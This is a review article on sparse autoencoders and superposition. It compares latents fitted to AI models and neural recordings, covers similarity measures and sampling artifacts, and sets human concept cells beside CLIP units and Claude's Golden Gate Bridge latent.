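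The difference matters for anyone who monitors a model by reading a single unit or latent. What the unit or latent responds to can't drift while the weights stay frozen, but fine-tuning may change it. Developers can then run the same inputs through both versions and see exactly which activations changed. Driscoll and colleagues could make this comparison only for the cells they could find again.

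## Sparse autoencoders applied to neural recordings

SAEs find features that are spread over many units, which gives neuroscientists a reason to try them on neural recordings. The idea behind SAEs also came partly from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse code for natural images, and the resulting directions resembled the edges that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly.

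Researchers use SAEs to study brain data in three ways. Some fit an SAE to recorded activity, or to a model trained on recordings, to learn what information the neurons carry. Others fit one to an AI model and test whether the SAE's latents predict brain activity. Still others use SAEs to compare a brain with a network that may mix the same features differently. Only directions learned from the neurons themselves could reveal superposition in a brain.

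### An SAE on a decoder of mouse vision

POYO+ is a network trained on recordings from 256 mice to decode what a mouse saw and did from calcium imaging of its visual cortex. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) fitted an SAE to the output of its last attention layer, which consists of 64 numbers at each moment. The SAE had 192 latents and kept the 20 largest. It explained 88.5% of the variance in the decoder's output.

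They then inserted the SAE into the decoder and tested it on recordings of mice watching stripes that moved in one of eight directions at one of five temporal frequencies. Without the SAE, the decoder identified the direction and the frequency about 45% of the time each. With it, accuracy on both stayed above 40%, compared with 12.5% for guessing the direction and 20% for guessing the frequency. The R² for predicting the mouse's running speed fell from 0.57 to about 0.52.

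The latents were more sharply tuned than the decoder's original outputs. The median original output responded to 90% of the 40 combinations of direction and frequency, and the median latent to 40%. That is still 16 combinations, so a typical latent was far from detecting one kind of stripe. Freeman and colleagues made the tuning maps by plotting each latent against the probabilities that the decoder assigned to each direction and frequency, not against the stripes on the screen. The decoder was wrong more than half the time, so a sharp map shows that a latent follows the decoder's guess, but not necessarily the stripes.

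When the researchers deleted the latents for one direction by setting them to zero, the decoder became much worse at recognizing that direction and hardly worse at the others. They also examined two types of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP cells. A simple classifier could tell from the latents which type a recording came from, although nobody had trained the decoder to report this. Deleting the latents linked to SST cells lowered the classifier's accuracy for that type from 0.73 to 0.56 and left its accuracy for VIP cells unchanged. Some information about SST cells remained because other latents mixed the two types.

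This SAE was trained on the decoder's activations, not the neurons'. The decoder combines many cells over a stretch of time, adds a task signal, and learns to predict direction and frequency. Its last layer has to separate the eight directions for the final readout to work, however the neurons code them. The direction latents therefore mainly show that the decoder learned its task, and the deletions show that the decoder relies on them. The cell-type result is better evidence about biology. VIP cells are known for strong direction tuning, and the latents linked to them had more and larger negative weights for direction in eight separately trained SAEs.

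### Clusters of responses and a borrowed dictionary

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used K-means clustering rather than an SAE to learn directions from recorded activity. K-means sorts the responses to many images into groups and takes each group's average pattern as a direction. In an image network, these directions scored slightly better than an SAE's on the paper's measure of interpretability, which is based on how alike the images that most activate a direction look.

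They then analysed recordings from 449 sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, an area for recognizing objects, and from 159 neurons in a nearby face area. A third dataset came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of eight people viewing thousands of photographs. fMRI measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. In all three datasets, they found directions easier to interpret than single units. This result is striking for the face area because the team that recorded it had reported that each neuron there follows one meaningful property of a face.

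Some of this advantage comes from the method itself. K-means groups images that evoke similar activity, and images that look alike tend to do so, so a cluster's top images should resemble each other in almost any system. Klindt and colleagues found the same gap between clusters and units in untrained networks, which fits this explanation. The clusters also matched better than voxels across people and scanning sessions, but a direction that averages many noisy voxels would do so even if it meant nothing. And because K-means assigns each image to a single group, it can't separate several features in the same image, which is the main purpose of an SAE.

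In *Can neurons speak?* (June 2026), Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues trained an encoder to predict CLIP's activity for a film frame from the spikes the frame evoked in the mouse visual system. CLIP is a model that places images and captions in a shared space. A language model, which they did not retrain, then described the scene from the predicted activity. They also passed the predicted activity through an SAE with 49,152 latents that other researchers had trained on CLIP.

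The descriptions carried some information about scenes kept out of the encoder's training. Marin-Llobet and colleagues scored each description's similarity in meaning to a reference caption, with 1 for identical and about 0 for unrelated. The average was 0.37 on a held-out stretch in the middle of a film. On 18 held-out photographs it was 0.28, compared with 0.22 when they paired descriptions with the wrong photographs. In a separate analysis, a random caption scored about 0.28, and the encoder needed about 30 neurons from the primary visual cortex to reach that score. The method accepts a single neuron as input, but one neuron is not enough for a meaningful description.

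Marin-Llobet and colleagues used the SAE to compare three types of inhibitory cell. The latents that stood out concerned small rounded objects for PV cells, vehicles for SST cells and lighting for VIP cells. These lists of latents barely changed when the researchers resampled moments of the film 200 times, but this doesn't test whether they would change with other cells or other mice. The sample pooled 73 PV cells, 49 SST cells and only 33 VIP cells from different animals. With so few VIP cells, a vague description of a dark room could reflect poor decoding as much as sensitivity to light. Every latent also comes from CLIP, so the SAE can't reveal features that mice represent but CLIP doesn't. The researchers suggest training the SAE together with the encoder to get round this.

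### Predicting brain activity from an AI model's latents

An encoding model predicts the response of a voxel as a weighted sum of numbers that describe the stimulus. These numbers can come from an AI model's activity, and for several years researchers have used language models this way to predict brain responses to speech. The weights are hard to interpret. In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) attribute this difficulty to superposition in the word embeddings that supply the numbers.

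The earlier code with three features in two units shows why. The direction of feature 1 is (1, 0), and the directions of features 2 and 3 add up to (−1, 0). If a regression gives a voxel the weights (1, 0), we can equally say that feature 1 excites the voxel or that features 2 and 3 suppress it. Zeng and Gallant rewrote the embeddings as a longer list of sparse, non-negative "concept atoms", so that each weight refers to one concept. Their model predicted fMRI responses to stories as well as the original embeddings did, and it separated overlapping maps for time, space and number. Their method undoes superposition in the embeddings, so these results are not evidence of superposition in the listeners' brains.

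Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, applied the approach to a language model that takes context into account. Eight people in a scanner heard 200 sentences three times each. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B and described each one by the average activation of about 32,000 SAE latents. They added the sentence's surprisal, a measure of how improbable its words are under the language model. For each voxel, one regression selected the useful latents and another used them to predict responses to held-out sentences.

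About 18 latents per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as the model's full activity. Surprisal alone was enough to predict voxels that respond strongly to hard sentences. The latents greatly improved predictions for voxels that prefer abstract or concrete sentences, and the selected latents matched what earlier studies had found by other means. For example, in 156 of 160 voxels that prefer abstract sentences, the regression selected a latent for scenery, with a weight that meant scenery lowered the response.

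The method also found a new pattern among voxels that responded reliably to language but followed neither difficulty nor abstractness. Of these, 32 shared a set of latents for relationships, pronouns and people doing things. Lepori and colleagues then searched 1,490 similar voxels for the same pattern. In the five participants with enough matching voxels, 80% of the matches lay in the left temporoparietal junction, which other studies link to thinking about other people's minds. Among voxels that the same latents predicted well but with different signs, only 23% lay there. This is good support for the label, because the search did not use the voxels' locations.

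Their SAE arranges its latents in nested sets, from general ones that roughly reconstruct the model's activity to increasingly specific ones. The regressions mostly selected latents from the 128 most general, which make up 0.4% of the total. Lepori and colleagues interpret this as a correspondence between what organizes language in the model and in the brain. A more mundane explanation is that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its signal may average away anything specific, as they acknowledge. And although they checked that the specific sets contained active latents, a latent that is active in only two of 200 sentences provides little data for fitting a regression.

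Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used much more data, from eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. They had GPT-4 sort latents from GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B into types such as semantic and syntactic, and human judges disagreed with 14% of the labels. The semantic latents alone reached 94% of the best prediction score. The model activity that the SAEs failed to reconstruct predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.03. Before looking at the results, Guo and colleagues used three earlier research programmes to predict which brain regions should follow which kinds of meaning. The observed pattern agreed with the prediction at a rank correlation of 0.72.

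Another approach matches each voxel to the single latent most similar to it, without regression. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* to compare six image models with people viewing photographs. The best match across all voxels had a similarity of 0.76, but the average voxel's best match was about 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the voxel's variance. Before comparing, they removed the step that sets negative values to zero, so the values they matched were not sparse.

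All these studies describe voxels in a vocabulary learned from an AI model. As Lepori and colleagues point out, it matters little for this purpose whether the latents are the features the AI model really uses. They only need to be interpretable and predict responses to new stimuli. But if a voxel takes 18 latents to describe, its neurons don't necessarily each respond to 18 things, since a voxel containing 18 groups of specialized neurons would look the same.

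### Why superposition makes two systems look different

Neuroscientists often score how similar a network's activity is to a brain's. If either or both are in superposition, the score depends on how each arranges its features as well as on which features they share.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) asks whether the pairs of stimuli that evoke similar activity in one system also do so in the other. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what it measures when activity is y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features and each column of A is a feature's direction. With many stimuli, and features that are uncorrelated and equally variable, the score depends only on the table G = AᵀA, which holds the overlap between every pair of directions. For systems a and b it is

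Σ GₐG_b / √(Σ Gₐ² × Σ G_b²),

where each sum runs over all entries of the tables. Rotating a code doesn't change G, so RSA ignores rotations, as it should. But it doesn't ignore a different choice of overlaps.

Suppose two networks store the same three features in two units. The first places the feature directions 120 degrees apart. The second puts feature 3 on one unit and features 1 and 2 on the other, with opposite signs. The formula gives a similarity of 4/√(4.5 × 5), or 0.84, although the features are identical.

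The loss is larger when there are many features. If each system mixes n features into m units at random, the expected score is about m/(m + n). Two networks with the same 1,000 features in 100 units would score about 0.09, while two networks that share only half their features, but keep them all at right angles, would score 0.5. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that pairs sharing fewer features sometimes scored higher than pairs sharing all of them. Another standard measure, centred kernel alignment, follows the same formula, and scores from linear regression fall in a similar way.

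Superposition can also lower scores on similarity measures that match single units. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) give an example in which a unit in one system carries one feature and a unit in another mixes that feature equally with two others. The correlation between the two units is at most 1/√3, or 0.58. Longon et al. also trained small networks twice on the same 64 features from different random starts, and the networks arranged the features differently. Matching SAE latents instead of units raised the similarity score when the networks had 16 or 32 units, but lowered it when they had only eight and shared fewer features.

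In trained image networks the gain was less consistent. For two copies of the classifier ResNet50, SAEs raised the score in a deep layer and lowered it in a middle one. When Liu and colleagues compared two vision models, DINO and CLIP, one model's latents usually predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. But they had trained the SAEs on both models at once, partly to reconstruct each model's activity from the other's latents. That is nearly the same task as the test, so it may account for some of the improvement.

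To compare image networks with brains, Longon and colleagues applied SAEs to the networks but not to the fMRI data, which they considered too limited to train a reliable SAE. The latents predicted voxels in high-level visual areas better than the networks' raw activity did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. This suggests that superposition had hidden some of what the networks share with the brain. But an SAE also gives the regression more predictors and a nonlinear step, and Longon and colleagues accept that it may have built new representations rather than uncovered existing ones. For language, Lepori and colleagues found that latents only equalled the raw activity.

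Liu and colleagues assume that two systems arrange their features in unrelated ways. They note that visual neurons have similar tuning across individuals and even species, so the loss of similarity between two brains may be smaller than the formula predicts. They leave open whether their results apply to neural recordings.

### How a small sample creates overlap

Of the studies that used brain data, only one learned its directions from recorded brain activity:

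| Study | Source of the directions | Brain data |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues | a decoder trained on recordings | calcium imaging in mice |
| Klindt and colleagues | recorded responses, by clustering | monkey neurons, human fMRI |
| Marin-Llobet and colleagues | an image model | spikes in mice |
| Zeng and Gallant | word embeddings | human fMRI |
| Lepori and colleagues, Guo and colleagues | language models | human fMRI |
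| Mao and colleagues, Longon and colleagues | image models | human fMRI |

Fitting an SAE directly to neurons could easily produce a false finding of superposition. Suppose a cortical area has 20,000 neurons and represents 500 features in orthogonal directions. Each feature is spread over the whole area, so every neuron responds to many features. The area still has 40 times as many neurons as features, and a decoder that reads the whole area can recover each feature without interference. Elhage and colleagues describe this possibility, in which every neuron helps represent every input but the code has no more features than dimensions.

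Now suppose researchers record 200 of these neurons. At most 200 directions can be at right angles to one another in a space with 200 axes, so the 500 features have to overlap in the recording, although they don't interfere with each other in the brain. Two of them typically overlap by about 1/√200, or 0.07. If 20 other features are present at strength 1, their combined interference in reading a feature is typically about 0.32.

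An SAE that worked perfectly would only make the mistake more convincing. If ten of the 500 features are present at a time, K·log(N/K) is about 39, so 200 neurons could well be enough to recover all 500. The researchers would find more features than units, with overlapping directions that could be read out accurately. This would be superposition in their sample, but they would be wrong to attribute it to the area.

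The problem arises because each feature is spread over many neurons. If each feature instead had 40 neurons of its own, every recorded neuron would respond to only one feature, so the sample would show no false overlap. But it would contain no neurons for about two thirds of the features.

Recording more neurons only slowly makes it easier to tell whether features overlap in the whole area. If m of an area's M neurons are recorded and the features don't overlap in the whole area, their typical overlap in the sample is √((1 − m/M)/m). If the features point in random directions, and so overlap slightly in the whole area, it is √(1/m). With 200 of 20,000 neurons, these values are 0.0704 and 0.0707, which no experiment could tell apart. With 10,000 neurons, they are 0.007 and 0.010.

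Sampling lowers similarity scores in the same way. By Liu and colleagues' formula, two separate samples of 200 neurons from this area of the same brain would score about 200/700, or 0.29, although both carry the same 500 features. With 2,000 neurons in each sample, the score would be about 0.8.

### Scarce data and noise

An SAE needs many examples of a feature to learn its direction. Guo and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would appear 50,000 times. In the photograph experiments used by Klindt, Mao and Longon and their colleagues, each person saw up to 10,000 images, so a feature that occurs in one image in 10,000 would appear in only one.

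Researchers could record for longer, but the neurons' tuning may drift in the meantime. They could also combine animals, but each animal contributes different neurons, so the recordings don't share a set of axes on which to fit one SAE. A decoder or encoder trained across many animals solves this by translating every recording into one common space. This makes the designs that Freeman and Marin-Llobet and their colleagues chose appealing, and it is also why their latents are defined in the common space rather than on the neurons.

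Noise is another difficulty, because an SAE learns to reconstruct all the activity it receives, including noise. If half of the variance in a recording is independent noise in each neuron, an SAE that captured only the features would explain half of the variance. An SAE that explained 88.5%, as Freeman and colleagues' SAE did for the much cleaner output of a decoder, would be fitting noise. Shared fluctuations are harder to detect, because a change in arousal affects many neurons together and the SAE could represent it with a latent. Researchers can check for noise by fitting an SAE to the response to one presentation of a stimulus and using it to predict the response to the next. Independent noise will not repeat, but arousal might if it follows the order of the stimuli.

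### Intervening along a direction

In a language model, researchers can strengthen a latent and see whether the output changes as its label predicts. Nobody has done the equivalent in the brain for any of these dictionaries. Freeman and colleagues made their deletions in the decoder, though they compare them to lesion experiments. Guo and colleagues altered a language model's activity and measured how well it then predicted brain activity, without intervening in the brain.

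Incomplete recordings also limit how much effect an intervention can have. In the example with 20,000 neurons, the 200 recorded ones carry about 1% of each feature's signal. If researchers used light to drive those 200 exactly as the feature does, the effect on a later area that reads the full direction would be about a hundredth of normal. Unchanged behaviour would therefore not show that the direction was meaningless.

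Researchers can already run a weaker test using new stimuli. If latents suggest that certain voxels respond to descriptions of people, researchers can write sentences that vary this content while holding length and difficulty fixed. Lepori and colleagues propose work of this kind. Such experiments could confirm that the voxels respond to descriptions of people, but they would not show that the rest of the brain uses the signal.

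### What would count as evidence of superposition in a brain

For superposition, Shi and colleagues require that feature directions overlap and that a stated decoder can recover the features. Both conditions would have to hold for the whole population that a later area reads, not just for the recorded cells.

One practical test for real overlap is to split the recorded neurons in two and measure the overlaps separately in each half. Real overlap should appear in both halves, while a pair of features that overlaps strongly in one half because of sampling will usually not do so in the other. A large overlap in a single sample isn't enough, because 500 features form almost 125,000 pairs, and in a sample of 200 neurons a few of these would exceed 0.3 by chance. The pairs should also be unrelated in content, since directions for dogs and wolves may overlap because both contain a direction for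 fur.

Pairs that pass this test are good candidates for the behavioural test described earlier, which looks for errors when two features appear together. If the size of the overlap predicted how often an animal made these errors, that would be stronger evidence than any reconstruction score, because it concerns what the animal can read from its own neurons. But slight overlaps, such as the roughly 0.007 that random directions produce in a population of 20,000 neurons, would be undetectable in both the recording and the behaviour unless many features were present together.

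Studying a small nervous system would remove the sampling problem, since whole-brain imaging can cover much of the roundworm's 300 or so neurons. Researchers could then compare the number of features they recover with the total number of neurons. If they found fewer features than neurons, though, that could be because a worm has few things to represent, in which case the result would be weak evidence about cortex.

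## Concept cells and concept-like units in artificial networks

Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a memory region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Each one responds to a single person, place or thing across different pictures and names. They look like strong support for the neuron doctrine. Researchers often compare artificial units and SAE latents with equally clear labels to concept cells.

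### The cell that responded to one actress

Researchers can record single human neurons only in rare clinical situations. When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or so to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can pick up spikes from nearby cells. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units in eight such patients. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and in a later session saw three to eight different pictures of each thing that had made a unit respond.

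Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. One unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and hardly or not at all for the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the written words "Halle Berry". Since a face and a written name share no simple visual trait, the unit's response must depend on something more abstract.

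Such complete invariance was uncommon, as only eight of the 132 responsive units also responded selectively to the name. Of the 51 invariant units, eight responded to two different people or things, though six of these eight probably combined spikes from several cells.

### How many things one cell responds to

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell stands for one concept, partly because they had found effective pictures so quickly. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things and each cell responds to only one of them, a session with 42 units and 88 randomly chosen pictures would yield fewer than 0.4 responsive units on average. The actual average was 7.9. The patients knew many of the pictured people well, which improves the odds, but the improvement would have to be at least twentyfold to explain the difference.

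Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated the share of stimuli that a typical cell responds to in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006). They counted a response when a unit fired at least two spikes and exceeded its baseline by five standard deviations. For each of 34 sessions, they used the number of pictures that had made any unit respond to calculate the probability of each possible share. The average across sessions was 0.54%, and they considered 0.2 to 1% the most likely range.

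The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so at 0.54%, a typical picture activates about 5 million of them. By the same figure, each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of the things an adult recognizes. The code is therefore sparse, but many cells represent each thing. If the cells for each thing are a random selection, two unrelated things have about 29,000 cells in common, or 0.5% of the cells for each. A later area that receives input from many cells could easily distinguish the two things, although the activity of a single cell would not be enough.

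By this estimate, concept cells are polysemantic even though the region has far more neurons than there are things an adult can recognize, so superposition isn't the reason. But the items to represent could outnumber the neurons if the region also encodes a very large number of individual memories.

The true share could be lower than this estimate because electrodes miss silent neurons and researchers chose pictures that were likely to evoke responses. It could also be higher if some of the unresponsive cells have a different function. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of those cells, the average rose to 0.9%.

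They also assumed that all cells respond to the same share of stimuli, in which case an average session should have had about 16 responsive units, twice the number observed. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this assumption on later recordings and found that it fitted very badly. In the hippocampus, a model with two groups fitted well, with about 7% of the cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% to about 0.1%. By these figures, about two fifths of the cells that respond to at least one of 100 pictures come from the small, broadly tuned group. Even a cell in the highly selective group would respond to 10 to 30 of the things an adult recognizes. The model fitted less well in other areas, and real cells may vary continuously instead of forming two groups.

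### Context and association

If a concept cell's response depended on the situation, the cell would have nonlinear mixed selectivity, like the prefrontal neurons described earlier. In rodents and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often do change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in 737 units from nine patients. In each session, a patient learned four short stories, usually two about each of two people, and then retold each story from memory. In one story, the narrator met the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas.

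While the patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded more to one of the two people (or, in a few sessions, places) than to the other. Of these, 32 responded about equally in both stories. A decoder that used all the units in a session identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers could follow 22 of the 33 units while patients retold the stories. Sixteen of them fired more when the patient was about to name the preferred person, and none depended on the story.

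This is good evidence that the responses of concept cells don't depend on this kind of context. It is weaker evidence that no cells code for a person in a particular story, because such cells might be very rare. If each story activated 0.1% of cells, only about three of the 737 units would respond to any of the four stories. Similarly, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that the reactivation of concept neurons during sleep reflects the contents of remembered events but not their order.

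Concept cells do change with experience. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, review evidence that a cell can quickly begin responding to a second person after the patient learns to associate the two. They also show a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played boxers in the *Rocky* films, but not to the films' star, Sylvester Stallone. The cell's two meanings are related, unlike cats and cars, but no ordinary category includes both men and excludes Stallone.

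Another recent study attributes some of these responses to visual similarity, describing "feature neurons" whose firing depends on visual features that faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the researchers showed each picture only once and set a low threshold for a response. They add that the responses came about 438 milliseconds after the picture, too late for visual perception. Quian Quiroga helped discover concept cells and so has a stake in the dispute, but visual similarity can't easily explain a response to a written name. It could still explain the responses of the many units that did not respond to names.

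### Spider-Man in CLIP and a bridge in Claude

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found similar units in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One unit in its image encoder responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to photographs and caricatures of Donald Trump, and to his campaign slogans. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated this unit to different degrees. Of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. Photographs of close associates, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly.

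Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 units from the same layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet interpretable. But CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of units rather than a unit for each person. The OpenAI researchers also reported that CLIP could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, although they found no unit for the city. They suspected that information about the city lay along a direction or on a more complicated surface.

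Three years later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used SAEs to search for such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Their largest SAE had 34 million latents. The strongest activations of one latent were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fired on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* likens the latent to the Jennifer Aniston cell. Both respond to one subject in several forms, but they differ in other ways:

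| | Concept cells | CLIP's Trump unit | Golden Gate latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | a cell | a unit | a direction |
| Carriers per concept | millions of cells | one main unit, with weaker responses in others | depends on the size of the SAE |
| Inputs tested | about 90 pictures | about 650 labelled images, plus a search of a large collection | samples of millions of tokens |
| Effect of turning it up | unknown | not tested directly | changes the model's answers |

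### Cells, directions and the number of carriers

The Golden Gate latent is a direction in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their latents copied units in earlier layers. For 82% of a random sample of latents in a smaller SAE, no such unit had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of their paper, argues that a correlation of 0.3 is far more than chance would produce, so some units may still loosely follow a latent's concept.

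Although a concept cell is a single neuron, the brain may still represent a concept as a direction in the space of neural activity, where each neuron is one axis. If 5 million cells respond to a picture of Aniston, their joint activity is a pattern across a billion neurons. A later brain area could read the whole pattern, in which case each recorded cell would be only a small part of what it reads. The recordings can't show whether any later area relies on a single cell.

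Recent work on language models has found concepts represented both by single units and by patterns of activity. Herbst and colleagues identified such single units in mixture-of-experts models. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, researchers at Anthropic described activity patterns for emotions such as joy and anger in 2026. These patterns follow the emotion relevant to the current words, not a lasting state of a person in the text. By contrast, concept cells track a person's identity across situations.

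The number of neurons that carry a concept in the brain is a biological fact, though a poorly measured one. In a language model, the number of units found for a concept depends partly on the tool used to find them. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in an SAE with 1 million latents, two in an SAE with 4 million and eleven in the largest. A concept also tends to get a latent only if it is common enough in the training text. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. A missing latent, like CLIP's missing San Francisco unit, therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

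Latents are also much sparser than concept cells. In the largest SAE, fewer than 300 of the roughly 12 million latents that ever fired were active on an average token, so the average live latent was active on less than 0.0025% of tokens. Waydo and colleagues estimated that a cell responds to 0.54% of stimuli. The comparison is rough because the latents were measured on tokens and the cells on pictures, and because researchers choose the number of latents and the penalty that limits their activity.

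### Turning a concept up

Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate latent at ten times its highest natural value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly released a version of this altered model publicly. Templeton and colleagues also tested a latent that responds to errors in computer code. When they raised it on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. These interventions show that the latents can influence what the model does, but not exactly how the model uses them at ordinary strengths, because the altered values were far outside the natural range.

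The evidence for CLIP's units is less direct. OpenAI's researchers wrote dollar signs on a picture of a dog, which activated a unit for finance, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. But the dollar signs changed the input to the whole network, so other units could have contributed to the error.

Nobody knows what would happen if researchers made the Jennifer Aniston cell fire more. In their studies, Quian Quiroga, Rey and their colleagues recorded cells without stimulating them. Stimulating one of 5 million cells might have no noticeable effect, and current from an electrode would also reach its neighbours, which typically respond to unrelated things. The closest link to behaviour is that the cells fire before patients name a person, but this is a correlation. The cell might help to retrieve the name, or it might respond to a memory that other cells have already retrieved.

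### A clean response and a single meaning

Concept cells show that sparse codes for concepts can arise in a brain and be largely independent of how the concepts appear. Responding to one subject in both pictures and words therefore does not by itself make an artificial unit or latent an oddity of machine learning. Waydo and colleagues took their results as support for Barlow's view that, at high levels of the brain, few neurons are active and each conveys a lot. But a neuron that conveys a lot can still have more than one meaning.

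Researchers name a concept cell based on the pictures they happened to show, and a cell with 50 or more meanings will often respond to only one picture out of a hundred. Testing more inputs helps, but the name also depends on the threshold for counting a response. When Waydo and colleagues lowered the threshold from five standard deviations to three, the estimated share of stimuli that a cell responds to rose from 0.54% to 1.2%. Some of the additional responses were probably noise.

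In an artificial network, researchers can measure activations below the threshold without noise. Templeton and colleagues had a stronger Claude model rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate latent for how well the text matched the label. The strongest activations matched well, while weaker ones included text about other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from the published graph that fewer than 10% of the latent's activations fit its label, and that the text at a typical activation is unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the strongest activations affect the model most. This is a fair defence of the label as a description of the latent's main effect, but not as a complete account of its meaning.

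Goh and colleagues avoided the term "concept neurons" for CLIP's units because they thought it might lead people to overinterpret the units. They compared the units to topics instead, since a unit for a person also responds, more weakly, to things associated with that person. That description may also suit concept cells, since one responded to both Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren.
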